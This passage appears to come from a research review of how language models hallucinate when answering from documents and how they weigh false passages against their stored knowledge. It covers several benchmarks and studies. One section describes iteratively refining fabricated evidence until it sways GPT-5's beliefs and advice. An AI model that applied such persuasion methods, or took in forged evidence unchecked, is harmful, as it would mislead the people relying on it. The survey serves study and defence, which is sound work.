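| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.82% | 49.50% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.84% | 57.44% |

The first column is the better measure of whether correct text eliminates errors. For these models, correct text does not do so, although the best come within about two percentage points of zero. Across all 35 models, the median error rate on facts that were in the document was about 12%, with each model at the settings that gave it the highest overall accuracy.

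GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama fabricated nearly 15 times as often. Differences in how readily models decline to answer could explain this. Always giving an answer doesn't hurt a model on questions the document answers, but it makes the model fail every question the document doesn't answer. A test containing only answerable questions therefore can't detect the problem, and may reward it for the reason Kalai and colleagues gave about scoring.

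Model size doesn't explain the difference well. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the fabrication rate was 39.98% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 49.50% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 26.51% for the 405-billion-parameter model. Roig suggests that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training. That is plausible, but Roig compared finished models without varying their training.

Longer documents also make it harder for models to use the facts they contain. Qwen3 Coder 480B got 7% of single-document questions wrong at 32,000 tokens and 18% at 200,000. On questions that required several documents, its error rate rose from 7% to 39%. These multi-document errors also give the user a false answer, but Roig doesn't classify them as hallucinations, because a model can read every lease correctly and still miscount the leases.

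The software that runs a model can also affect its fabrication rate. At 32,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 6.35% on Nvidia hardware and 14.38% on AMD hardware. Roig suspects that different versions of the serving software caused the gap, since other models showed no comparable difference. A model's published rate may therefore not hold on a different installation.

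### Open-ended answers and stored knowledge

RIKER's questions require short answers about invented facts, so a model has nothing useful to add from memory. When people ask open-ended questions about real subjects, models often add information from their training. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, measured this in nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They split 200 Wikipedia articles into simple sentences, put 2 to 50 of these into the prompt, and asked the model to use the information to describe the subject.

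In one example, the supplied sentences said that the Boeing 717 is a jet airliner, that it has two engines and is therefore a twinjet, and that it has two columns of seats. GPT-4o repeated this and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers, which the text neither supports nor contradicts.

Even when the prompt supplied 50 sentences, about a third of the statements in the average response did not follow from them. The share was 33% for GPT-4o, 28% for Llama 3 70B and 51% for Phi-3, the smallest model. Tao and colleagues attribute all of these statements to stored knowledge, although the models may have invented some of them. An automatic comparison with Wikipedia found that the statements became more accurate as the prompt included more text, with most of the improvement coming from the first ten sentences.

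All of these additions are faithfulness hallucinations, but only the false ones are also factual hallucinations. The distinction matters to someone who wants a summary of a contract, because a clause that is common in such contracts may be missing from this one.

In a smaller test on 20 subjects, the researchers asked for an answer "using the provided context only", and nearly all the unsupported statements disappeared. The original request was looser, so the 30% figure probably reflects how models interpret open-ended requests more than an inability to stick to a document.

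With longer texts, the models also never used every sentence, and they drew most heavily on the first quarter. They may have been selecting by importance rather than position, because encyclopedia articles tend to begin with the most important facts and Tao and colleagues did not shuffle the sentences.

### Frontier models on FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests long answers from newer models, including the leading commercial ones. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the response must rely entirely on the document. Three AI models act as judges. They first reject any response that doesn't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports the remaining responses.

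Cheng and colleagues used a revised version of the benchmark in December 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, Grok 4 54.7% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, though OpenAI had already released the newer GPT-5.4 by then.

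Google DeepMind (2025) reported a best overall FACTS score of 68.8%. That score averages grounding with closed-book questions, web search and questions about images, so it doesn't measure how well a model uses a document. In the grounding test, one unsupported statement or an incomplete answer can make a whole response fail. A grounding score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that 24% of a model's statements are hallucinations. If each response makes ten separate statements, and each statement has a 2% chance of being unsupported, about 18% of responses will contain at least one unsupported statement.

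For the same reason, the FACTS scores can't be converted into Roig's fabrication rates. Roig tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini models and ran the experiments around Christmas 2025, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to the commercial models of late 2026. The perfect scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with profiles in TrapQA also don't indicate how those models would respond to a question about a pet deposit that the lease doesn't mention.

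Some of Roig's broader findings probably apply to commercial models too. In several separately developed model families, a low rate of fabrication did not guarantee a low rate of misreading, and most models did worse with very long documents. Commercial models probably have at least one of these problems, though possibly to a much smaller degree. The FACTS results show that the leading commercial models of early 2026 had not solved document-based answering. A chatbot with live search must also find the right document before it can answer from it.

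### Checking answers against a medical guideline

A second pass might catch errors that remain after a model has read the right text. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested this on 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines. GPT-5.4 first answered each question closed-book. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into individual claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim flagged as contradicting the passages, for up to three rounds.

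The supplied text was therefore used to correct an answer, whereas in the experiments above the model had it from the start. The researchers ran each question three times with each of four search methods, which gave 1,920 final answers. They reviewed every claim that the checker flagged in the first round, and a doctor confirmed those they considered false. After grouping repeats, they had 59 distinct errors.

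| Type of error | Share of the 59 errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose | 42.4% |
| Wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for "should be considered" | 23.7% |
| Wrong formal grade for a recommendation or its evidence | 13.6% |
| Correct statement applied to too many or too few patients | 10.2% |
| Reference to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the claim | 10.2% |

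Most of these errors are close to the correct answer. Masimov and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 often recalled a value from an older guideline or a neighbouring group of patients. Such errors are harder to notice than an invented drug or trial, because the text around the wrong number is correct.

After the corrections, the researchers found real errors in 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%). Those answers contained 49 false claims, 17 of which (35%) the correction step had introduced. The checker's mistakes were often the cause. In the first round, the checker flagged 606 claims, but only 284 were real hallucinations, and 235 agreed with the guideline. GPT-5.4 rewrote claims to resolve the checker's flags, so a mistaken flag could turn a correct claim into a false one.

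The 1.7% figure is almost certainly too low, because it counts only errors among claims that the checker still objected to at the end. To estimate what the checker missed, the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. If each of these were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one. The estimate is uncertain (0.7% to 6.7%), but even the low end would mean 95 false claims. The errors the doctor found were again small. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline says 170, and another presented a weaker recommendation as a strong one.

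The checking still helped, with 38 of the 59 distinct errors fully corrected. But a single run flagged only 36% to 41% of the 59, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Even when given the guideline, a checker can evidently miss a contradiction in one run and find it in the next.

### The claim of 100% elimination

Wood and Forbes (2024), of the company Acurai, make a much stronger claim in their title, *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*. They argue that models hallucinate in document-based answers when they confuse two similar noun phrases that refer to different things. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo was given several facts about calcium and asked for facts about magnesium, and it presented the calcium facts as facts about magnesium.

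Their system tries to prevent this by rewriting the prompt. It splits a question about the chemical and physical properties of calcium and magnesium into four questions, one for each combination of element and property type. It then turns the passages into short, self-contained statements and sends each question only the statements that concern it. Where a name could cause confusion, the system replaces it with a placeholder and restores it in the answer.

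The test used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers to questions that came with three passages each. Human annotators had marked statements that the passages didn't support. Wood and Forbes selected 37 cases in which GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo had contradicted the passages. They ran the rewritten prompts through the same models, compared the new answers with the passages, and judged all 37 to be free of hallucinations. They have published the answers so that others can check them.

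The result shows that rewriting can help with this kind of error, but it does not come close to showing that hallucinations are gone. Wood and Forbes calculate a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100% for the success rate, so the method could still fail on one such case in eleven. The interval is also valid only if the 37 cases are a random sample of the cases that matter, but they are all contradictions, from two related models, with three mostly relevant passages each. Wood and Forbes acknowledge that they have not tested other model families or prompts with many irrelevant passages, and that the method works only if the passages are true.

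Testing only failed answers also makes the method look more effective than it is. Language models usually vary their answers, so a model that contradicted a passage once might not do so a second time. Wood and Forbes don't report rerunning the original prompts, which would have shown how many of the 37 errors disappear without rewriting. They also left out questions that the models had originally answered correctly, so the test can't detect errors that the rewriting introduces. In the cardiology experiment, the correction step introduced a third of the known remaining errors.

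Their theory also does not explain all the other errors in this section. Attaching a date to the wrong job on a CV resembles mixing up calcium and magnesium. But when GPT-3.5 Turbo filled an empty work history with ten invented jobs, it had no second work history to confuse with the first.

The rewriting can also lose information. In the paper's example, the original passage describes calcium as a poor conductor of electricity compared with most other metals, but the rewritten version says only that it "is a conductor of electricity". The rewritten version also includes this fact and the melting point among the statements for the question about chemical properties, although the passage listed both as physical. A model that repeats such a statement would be faithful to the text in its prompt but would give the person asking a less accurate account than the original document.

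## Swapped names and fluent false passages in the first conflict tests

The tests above gave models reliable documents. The first experiments with false text, in 2020 and 2021, seemed to show that models often ignore it, even though it should do more harm than reliable text. Later experiments found that this was partly due to how researchers had written the test passages.

### BERT and unrelated passages

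In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in a missing word instead of writing whole answers. One item was "Allan Sandage works in the field of ___", where the answer is astronomy. They added different kinds of text to each item and recorded how often BERT's first guess was right.

| Text added | First guess correct |
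|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Wikipedia snippet relevant to the question | 63.6% |
| First paragraph found by a search system | 42.8% |
| Snippet about a different subject | 30.0% |
| Text written by another language model | 29.0% |

Relevant snippets more than doubled BERT's accuracy, and for dates of birth they raised it from 1.4% to 98.1%. Some errors remained, partly because the snippets didn't always contain the answer.

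The snippets about a different subject had almost no effect. Petroni and colleagues call them adversarial, but they didn't contradict the right answer. The one for Sandage described Gould's view of Darwinism and contained no claim about Sandage. The test therefore measured whether irrelevant text would change BERT's answers, not whether a false statement would.

BERT's training may explain why it handled unrelated text so well. BERT was trained both to predict missing words and to classify whether one block of text followed another in the original document. It classified at least 89% of the search results and relevant snippets as continuations of the question, but only 10% to 14% of the unrelated ones. Petroni and colleagues suggest that BERT gave less weight to text it classified as unrelated to the question. When they entered the question and the unrelated snippet as a single block, accuracy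 fell by 12.4 points. Unrelated text also reduced accuracy more in RoBERTa, a similar model without the next-sentence training. Both results fit the explanation, though RoBERTa differs from BERT in other ways too.

The results with text from another language model were an early sign that the protection was narrow. This text usually stayed on topic but was often wrong, and BERT classified at least 95% of it as a continuation. On questions about where and when people were born or died, it cut BERT's accuracy from 10.5% to 5.3%, while unrelated snippets cut it only to 9.5%. BERT could evidently ignore unrelated text much better than false text on the right subject.

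### Replacing the answer in a passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested direct contradictions. They took questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced that answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same type. One question was whom the United States fought in World War I. In the original passage, the country declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and in the altered one, it declared war on Taiwan. The model answered "Germany" with both passages.

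Longpre and colleagues wanted models to follow the passage, so they counted the second "Germany", which is true but unfaithful, as a hallucination. To measure how often models kept the original answer, they used the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original passages. With the altered passages, it gives 20 original answers, 50 substitute answers and 30 other answers. The ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or about 29%. It leaves out the 30 other answers, even though most of them are probably wrong. It also includes only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt, not from memory alone, so the model may never have stored some of the answers.

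The main tests used T5, another Google model. Longpre and colleagues trained it further on Natural Questions, a collection of questions with answers from Wikipedia, and gave it one retrieved passage per question. They then repeated the training with some altered passages to teach the model to follow the text.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio | After training with altered passages |
|---|---|---|
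| Used in training | 29.5% | 2.6% |
| New, but with answers that appeared in training | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| New, with answers that did not appear in training | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| From a different collection, about news | 9.3% | 0.6% |

The model rarely gave an answer that contradicted false text unless it had been trained to give that answer. The extra training raised its accuracy with unaltered passages from 32.9% to 40.0% on the third group. But afterwards the model almost never contradicted false text, which would be a drawback if a search returned a forged page.

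Larger models relied more on memory. On the first two groups of questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio was also higher when Longpre and colleagues trained models on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often. It was close to its minimum when the training passages always contained the answer. When training passages are often useless, a model can answer more questions correctly by relying on its memory.

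*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found much less resistance in models trained with several passages per question. Their memorization ratios were below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a set of trivia questions. The resistance in the 2021 experiment therefore came partly from training with a single, often unhelpful passage.

Longpre and colleagues also tried absurd replacements, such as a passage where the United Nations, instead of Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training. The later ClashEval test used finer degrees of implausibility.

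Human graders found that even the ordinary replacements fitted grammatically in only 84% of passages, compared with 98% for the original answers. A grammatical passage can still be incoherent. "The United States declared war on Taiwan" is grammatical, but the date and other details around it still describe the war with Germany.

### Fluent passages that support the other answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, compared altered passages with newly written ones on eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. In one altered passage, London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. when asked for the capital. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of altered passages, has similar faults. Its replacement program leaves pronouns and abbreviations unchanged and may put a foreign city into a phrase such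 as "born in [City], Illinois".

To avoid such faults, Xie and colleagues first asked each model for its answer and supporting background. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it from scratch. One passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites a government website as support, and places the royal palace in the city. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since the original answer was probably unstable.

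The table gives the memorization ratio on questions about people, places and works, by how many passages supported the model's original answer and how many contradicted it.

| Model | Two contradicting | One supporting, two contradicting | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% |
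| Vicuna 33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% |

When the prompt contained only passages that contradicted a model's answer, every model nearly always changed its answer. This refuted the general claim that models stick to what they have stored. Some models kept their original answers more often on a second set of yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, where the ratio ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for the small model Vicuna 7B.

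These figures include the acceptance of correct passages as well as false ones, because Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model had answered wrongly. On those questions, the contradicting passage gave the correct answer. Before the filtering, ChatGPT was right on 44.6% of the questions and wrong on 44.4%. It probably still gave up most of its right answers when a passage contradicted them. If its original answer was right on half of the remaining questions, and every answer it kept was a right one, it kept only about 7% of its right answers. The prompt also told models to answer from the supplied evidence, so they accepted some passages because they were following instructions.

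When the prompt contained one passage for each answer, most models preferred the one that agreed with their original answer. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it isn't necessarily a fault. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong pieces of evidence for opposite answers cancel out, so a model should keep the answer it started with. By that standard, a ratio of 43% or 65% means the models gave up their answers too easily. The comparison is only rough, since the two passages may not have been equally convincing.

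The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. Order changed GPT-4's rate by less than two percentage points. MisleadQA repeated the comparison of correct and false passages in 2026.

These models could also be worse than BERT at ignoring irrelevant text. When given one passage that wasn't about the question's subject, Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT did so 18.2% of the time, but it mostly said it was uncertain and gave its stored answer only 9.8% of the time.

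### How elaboration makes a false claim more persuasive

The new passages were more coherent than the altered ones, no longer contained clues to the original answer, and gave reasons to believe the new one. To test the effect of those reasons, Xie and colleagues showed ChatGPT one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, then cut one of them down to the bare answer. ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time with both passages intact, but only 18.8% of the time when that answer had no explanation. Cutting the supporting passage instead made almost no difference. Explanations therefore seem to matter mainly when a passage contradicts the model's stored answer.

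Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same pattern in 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their short version was a one-line false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. Their long version elaborated the false claim in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The long version raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). The one-line statement contains no leftover clues to the true answer, so fluent passages can't be persuasive only because they remove such clues.

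Length alone does not explain the effect either. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Adding 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older model. But the same kind of filler lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 39 in the Ministral 3 family.

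As in the 2021 experiment, larger models tended to keep their stored answers more often, partly because small models have fewer stored answers to keep. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt.

The wording of the question mattered more than the wording of the passage. For Qwen3 14B, replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of stored answers by 95 percentage points. A single figure for a model's resistance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the test was worded. The early tests did measure resistance, but some of it was resistance to clumsy or unexplained claims, which a skilled forger would avoid.

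### Fabricated evidence and GPT-5

Newer models are also vulnerable to well-written falsehoods. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate 4,800 false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-4.1 wrote the claims by distorting real news articles. The easy claims contained obvious falsehoods, while the hard ones stayed close to the article but subtly changed its conclusion.

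GPT-4.1 also fabricated the evidence, in three roles. The planner wrote a first draft, the reviewer checked it for conflicts with well-known facts, and the refiner rewrote it to remove those conflicts. The reviewing and refining steps could be repeated. The table gives GPT-5's average belief in the claims.

| Difficulty of claim | No evidence | First draft | One round of revision | Three rounds |
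|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 3.65 |
| Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

The first drafts of the fabricated evidence barely changed GPT-5's belief and made it slightly more sceptical of the medium and hard claims. After three rounds of revision, the evidence made GPT-5 lean towards believing those claims. The revised evidence also raised GPT-5's average belief in false claims that had circulated in the real world from 1.65 to 3.02. Testing only the first drafts would have wrongly suggested that GPT-5 resists fabricated evidence.

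Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by an average of 93.0% across the models. The percentage makes the increase sound larger than it is, because the scale starts at 1. GPT-5's belief in the hard claims doubled, from 1.94 to 3.91, but that increase is about half of the scale's range.

Some of the increase may be reasonable. Human experts gave the evidence an average credibility of 3.79 out of 5 and judged 89.5% of it credible, so people who couldn't check it might well have believed it too. A model may also have no stored knowledge of the news event behind a subtle distortion. The easy claims are a better test of whether evidence can outweigh knowledge, because models should already know enough to reject them. GPT-5's belief in the easy claims stayed just below 3, the midpoint of the scale.

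Evidence raised Qwen-Turbo's belief in the hard claims more when the model reasoned before answering (from 2.03 to 4.05) than when it didn't (from 2.09 to 3.36). Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to build on premises that fit together instead of questioning them. They also argue that larger models are more vulnerable, because Qwen2.5 72B ended with a higher belief in the hard claims than Qwen2.5 32B (3.85 compared with 3.69). But the larger model started with a higher belief, which rose by only 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the smaller model.

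The fabricated evidence affected advice as well as ratings. It changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations when Wan and colleagues sent the model 800 requests for advice on questions such as whether to get vaccinated. Many of these changes made cautious advice riskier.

To counter this, they had a model write a warning about the intent behind the evidence, which they placed before the evidence in the prompt. Warnings from GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-5's belief in the hard claims from 3.91 to 2.81. Warnings from GPT-5 itself lowered it only to 3.37, possibly because GPT-4.1 had written the evidence and was better at recognising its own methods. The reported scores cover only false claims, so the warnings might also lower belief in true ones. Lai and Huang's checking prompt had that side effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

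### Whether models discount unreliable sources

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured whether models consider the source of a claim they can't check. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. In one pair of documents, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalls that it is $9.5 billion. Models couldn't have stored these facts, so their answers depended only on the documents. Each document had a web address or a label showing its source, and the prompt told models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

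In the first task, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. The second task added a reliable document with a different answer. In the third, the model wrote a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and using a fact found only in the unreliable one counted as an error. The table gives error rates for anonymous documents, with *Britannica* as the reliable source.

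| Model | Anonymous document alone | Choosing between the two | Summarising the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 1.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 repeated the anonymous document's answer every time when that was its only source, but almost always chose *Britannica* when it had both. It could clearly tell the sources apart, but it didn't treat a bad source as equivalent to no source, despite instructions to do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but still failed almost half the time with an anonymous document and 71.3% of the time with fan fiction. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be lower for current ones.

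In their reasoning, too, the models sometimes failed to act on their judgement of a source. While planning one summary, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the story with caution. It then wrote that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the story.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into real news articles from Reuters and from unreliable websites. Gemini's error rate rose to 24.0%, but "I don't know" counted as an error and made up 22% of its responses, so it seldom adopted the unreliable site's version. When asked why it hadn't answered, it often responded that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, even though that was a good reason to answer from it.

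In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a similar ability to compare sources in 13 open-weight models. They showed each model two contradictory tables about an invented person or thing and measured how naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

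Repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences, leading models to favour it over a more credible source's claim. This is a problem for systems that search the web, where many pages may copy the same false claim from one another. A model that treats each copy as new evidence will overestimate the support for that claim.

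## Wrong values of increasing implausibility in the ClashEval test

Wan and colleagues made false claims more believable by rewriting the evidence for them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) changed the claims themselves, replacing the correct answer in a passage with values ranging from slightly wrong to absurd. They also recorded how confident models were before reading the passage. Their test therefore gives rough measures of both quantities in the odds rule, the model's initial belief and the strength of the evidence.

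### Six subjects and up to ten alterations

The questions come from a drug reference for clinicians, Associated Press news reports, and Wikipedia pages, including lists of Olympic records. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from these sources and helped filter out unsuitable questions.

| Subject | Questions | Alterations to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | Multiplied by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10 |
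| Figures in the news | 238 | The same ten factors |
| Olympic records | 191 | The same ten factors |
| Years | 200 | Moved by up to 100 years either way, in steps of 20 |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant or comical |
| Places | 200 | Slight, significant or comical |

These add up to 1,278 questions, although the paper's text gives a total of 1,294. For names, the three levels would turn Bob Green into Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

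Each model answered each question first without a retrieved passage, then with one containing either the correct answer or an altered one. The standard prompt instructed the model to use the passage and did not warn that it might be wrong. Any answer that differed from the reference counted as an error, so the test measures factual hallucination. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 3 model.

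### A drug dose from 3 to 300 milligrams

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for treating agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg, but the model answered 20 mg without a passage. Wu and colleagues show the model's answers with the correct passage and with four of its ten altered versions.

| Dose in the passage | Multiple of the correct dose | Model's answer |
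|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

The model accepted the correct dose and a moderately wrong one, 45 mg, but rejected the extremes. When it rejected a dose, it answered 20 mg, which was also wrong. It rejected 12 mg too, although 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is, possibly because a model that has often seen 20 mg doses mentioned has more reason to doubt a maximum below 20 mg than one above it.

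Other published examples show that the size of an alteration is an imperfect measure of its implausibility. The reference answer for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating is 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of over 700 kilometres per hour. Real skaters take more than twelve minutes. The model gave the same impossible time closed-book, then adopted an altered value ten times as long, about eight minutes, which is closer to the truth than the reference answer.

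The comical alterations can also reveal the right answer. Asked for a tennis player's doubles partner without a passage, the model named Tatiana Poutchek. When the passage named "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it correctly answered Sandy Gumulya. It also changed a birthplace from Kharkiv to the correct Simferopol after reading "Simpsonsopolis". It must have worked out the real names from the altered ones or from other details in the passages. Some of the resistance to absurd text may therefore come from leftover clues, as in the swapped-name tests.

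### Adopting a wrong answer and clinging to one

Wu and colleagues define one error measure for each kind of conflict:

- Context bias is the probability of a wrong final answer when the passage is wrong and the closed-book answer was right.
- Prior bias is the probability of a wrong final answer when the passage is right and the closed-book answer was wrong.

ClashEval describes the first as using the passage's answer and the second as keeping the model's own. But read literally, both definitions also include wrong answers that match neither. The main results count those separately, so the "adopted" column below shows how often models adopted the passage's answer.

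| Model | False passage: kept correct answer | False passage: adopted | False passage: other | Correct passage: used | Correct passage: clung to wrong answer | Correct passage: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
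| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 overrode their correct knowledge over 60% of the time, although the paper's summary reports that rate for models in general. Claude Opus did so about half as often. The rates also depend on the mix of alterations, and models would probably have adopted the wrong values more often if all the alterations had been mild.

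Every model gave up a correct answer for a false passage much more often than it kept a wrong answer despite a correct passage. GPT-4o made the first error in 60.8% of cases and the second in only 4.1%. A test with only false passages would not detect the second error, so a model that ignored every passage would get a perfect score.

The paper also lists context and prior biases of 15.7% and 2.1% for Claude Opus, about half the rates in the table. Those figures are shares of both kinds of conflict combined, which doesn't match the paper's definitions.

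Across all questions, including those the models could already answer, correct passages raised accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1% for GPT-4o and from 22.8% to 80.5% for Llama 3. With correct passages, GPT-4o reached 99.0% on names but only 86.3% on drug doses, so it still got about one dose question in seven wrong even though the passage contained the answer.

Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four more documents per question, chosen for their similarity to it. GPT-4o's adoption of false answers fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, while its use of correct passages fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. Claude Opus's adoption of false answers fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and its use of correct passages fell more, from 90.1% to 77.8%. With the two kinds of conflict weighted equally, the extra documents raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about seven points and lowered Claude's by about six.

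### How well the odds rule fits

Models adopted the altered values less often as those values moved further from the truth, and the decline was steeper in models that did better overall. Models also adopted the altered values less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. They could obtain these probabilities only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

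The odds rule predicts both trends. Suppose a model gives 20 mg a probability of 60%, 45 mg a probability of 10% and 300 mg a probability of 0.01%, and a passage makes the dose it states ten times as likely relative to the others. The odds of 20 mg over 45 mg start at 6 to 1, so a passage stating 45 mg puts that dose ahead by 10 to 6. The odds of 20 mg over 300 mg start at 6,000 to 1, and a passage stating 300 mg only cuts them to 600 to 1. An absurd value also suggests that the passage contains an error or a joke, which makes the passage weaker evidence.

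But confidence had a smaller effect than the rule suggests. Each 10-point rise in the probability of the closed-book answer lowered agreement with the passage by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject and model. With two possible answers, overturning a 99% belief takes 99 times as much evidence as overturning a 50% one. Yet on the fitted lines, agreement with the passage is only 5 to 22 points lower at 99% confidence than at 50%.

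Part of the explanation may be that token probability is a poor measure of belief. Llama 3's closed-book answers had an average probability of 73.2%, but only 22.8% were correct. GPT-4o was underconfident about Olympic records, with an average probability of 49.8% and an accuracy of 62.8%. This noise makes a real relationship look flatter. The models may also give too little weight to their own knowledge, as Kawada and Kellis found in arithmetic.

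The instructions also affect how often a model follows the passage. Wu and colleagues compared the standard prompt with a strict one, which told GPT-4 to rely only on the passage, and a loose one, which told it to use its own judgement as well. With the loose prompt, the model followed the passage less often, and its confidence had more effect on whether it did. Because the evidence in the passage was the same under both prompts, the slopes partly reflect how a model interprets its instructions, which the simple odds rule leaves out.

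### Correcting answers by comparing confidence

Wu and colleagues used the link with confidence to choose between a model's closed-book answer and the answer it gives with the passage. Their simpler method compares the average token probabilities of the two answers and keeps the closed-book answer if its probability is higher.

However, the two sets of probabilities are distributed very differently, so a second method compares each answer's rank within its own set. Suppose a closed-book answer has a probability of 80%, higher than most closed-book answers, and the answer with the passage has a probability of 95%, lower than most answers with a passage. The simpler method would choose the answer with the passage, while the rank method would choose the closed-book answer.

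The table shows accuracy on cases where exactly one of the two sources was right, with both kinds of conflict weighted equally.

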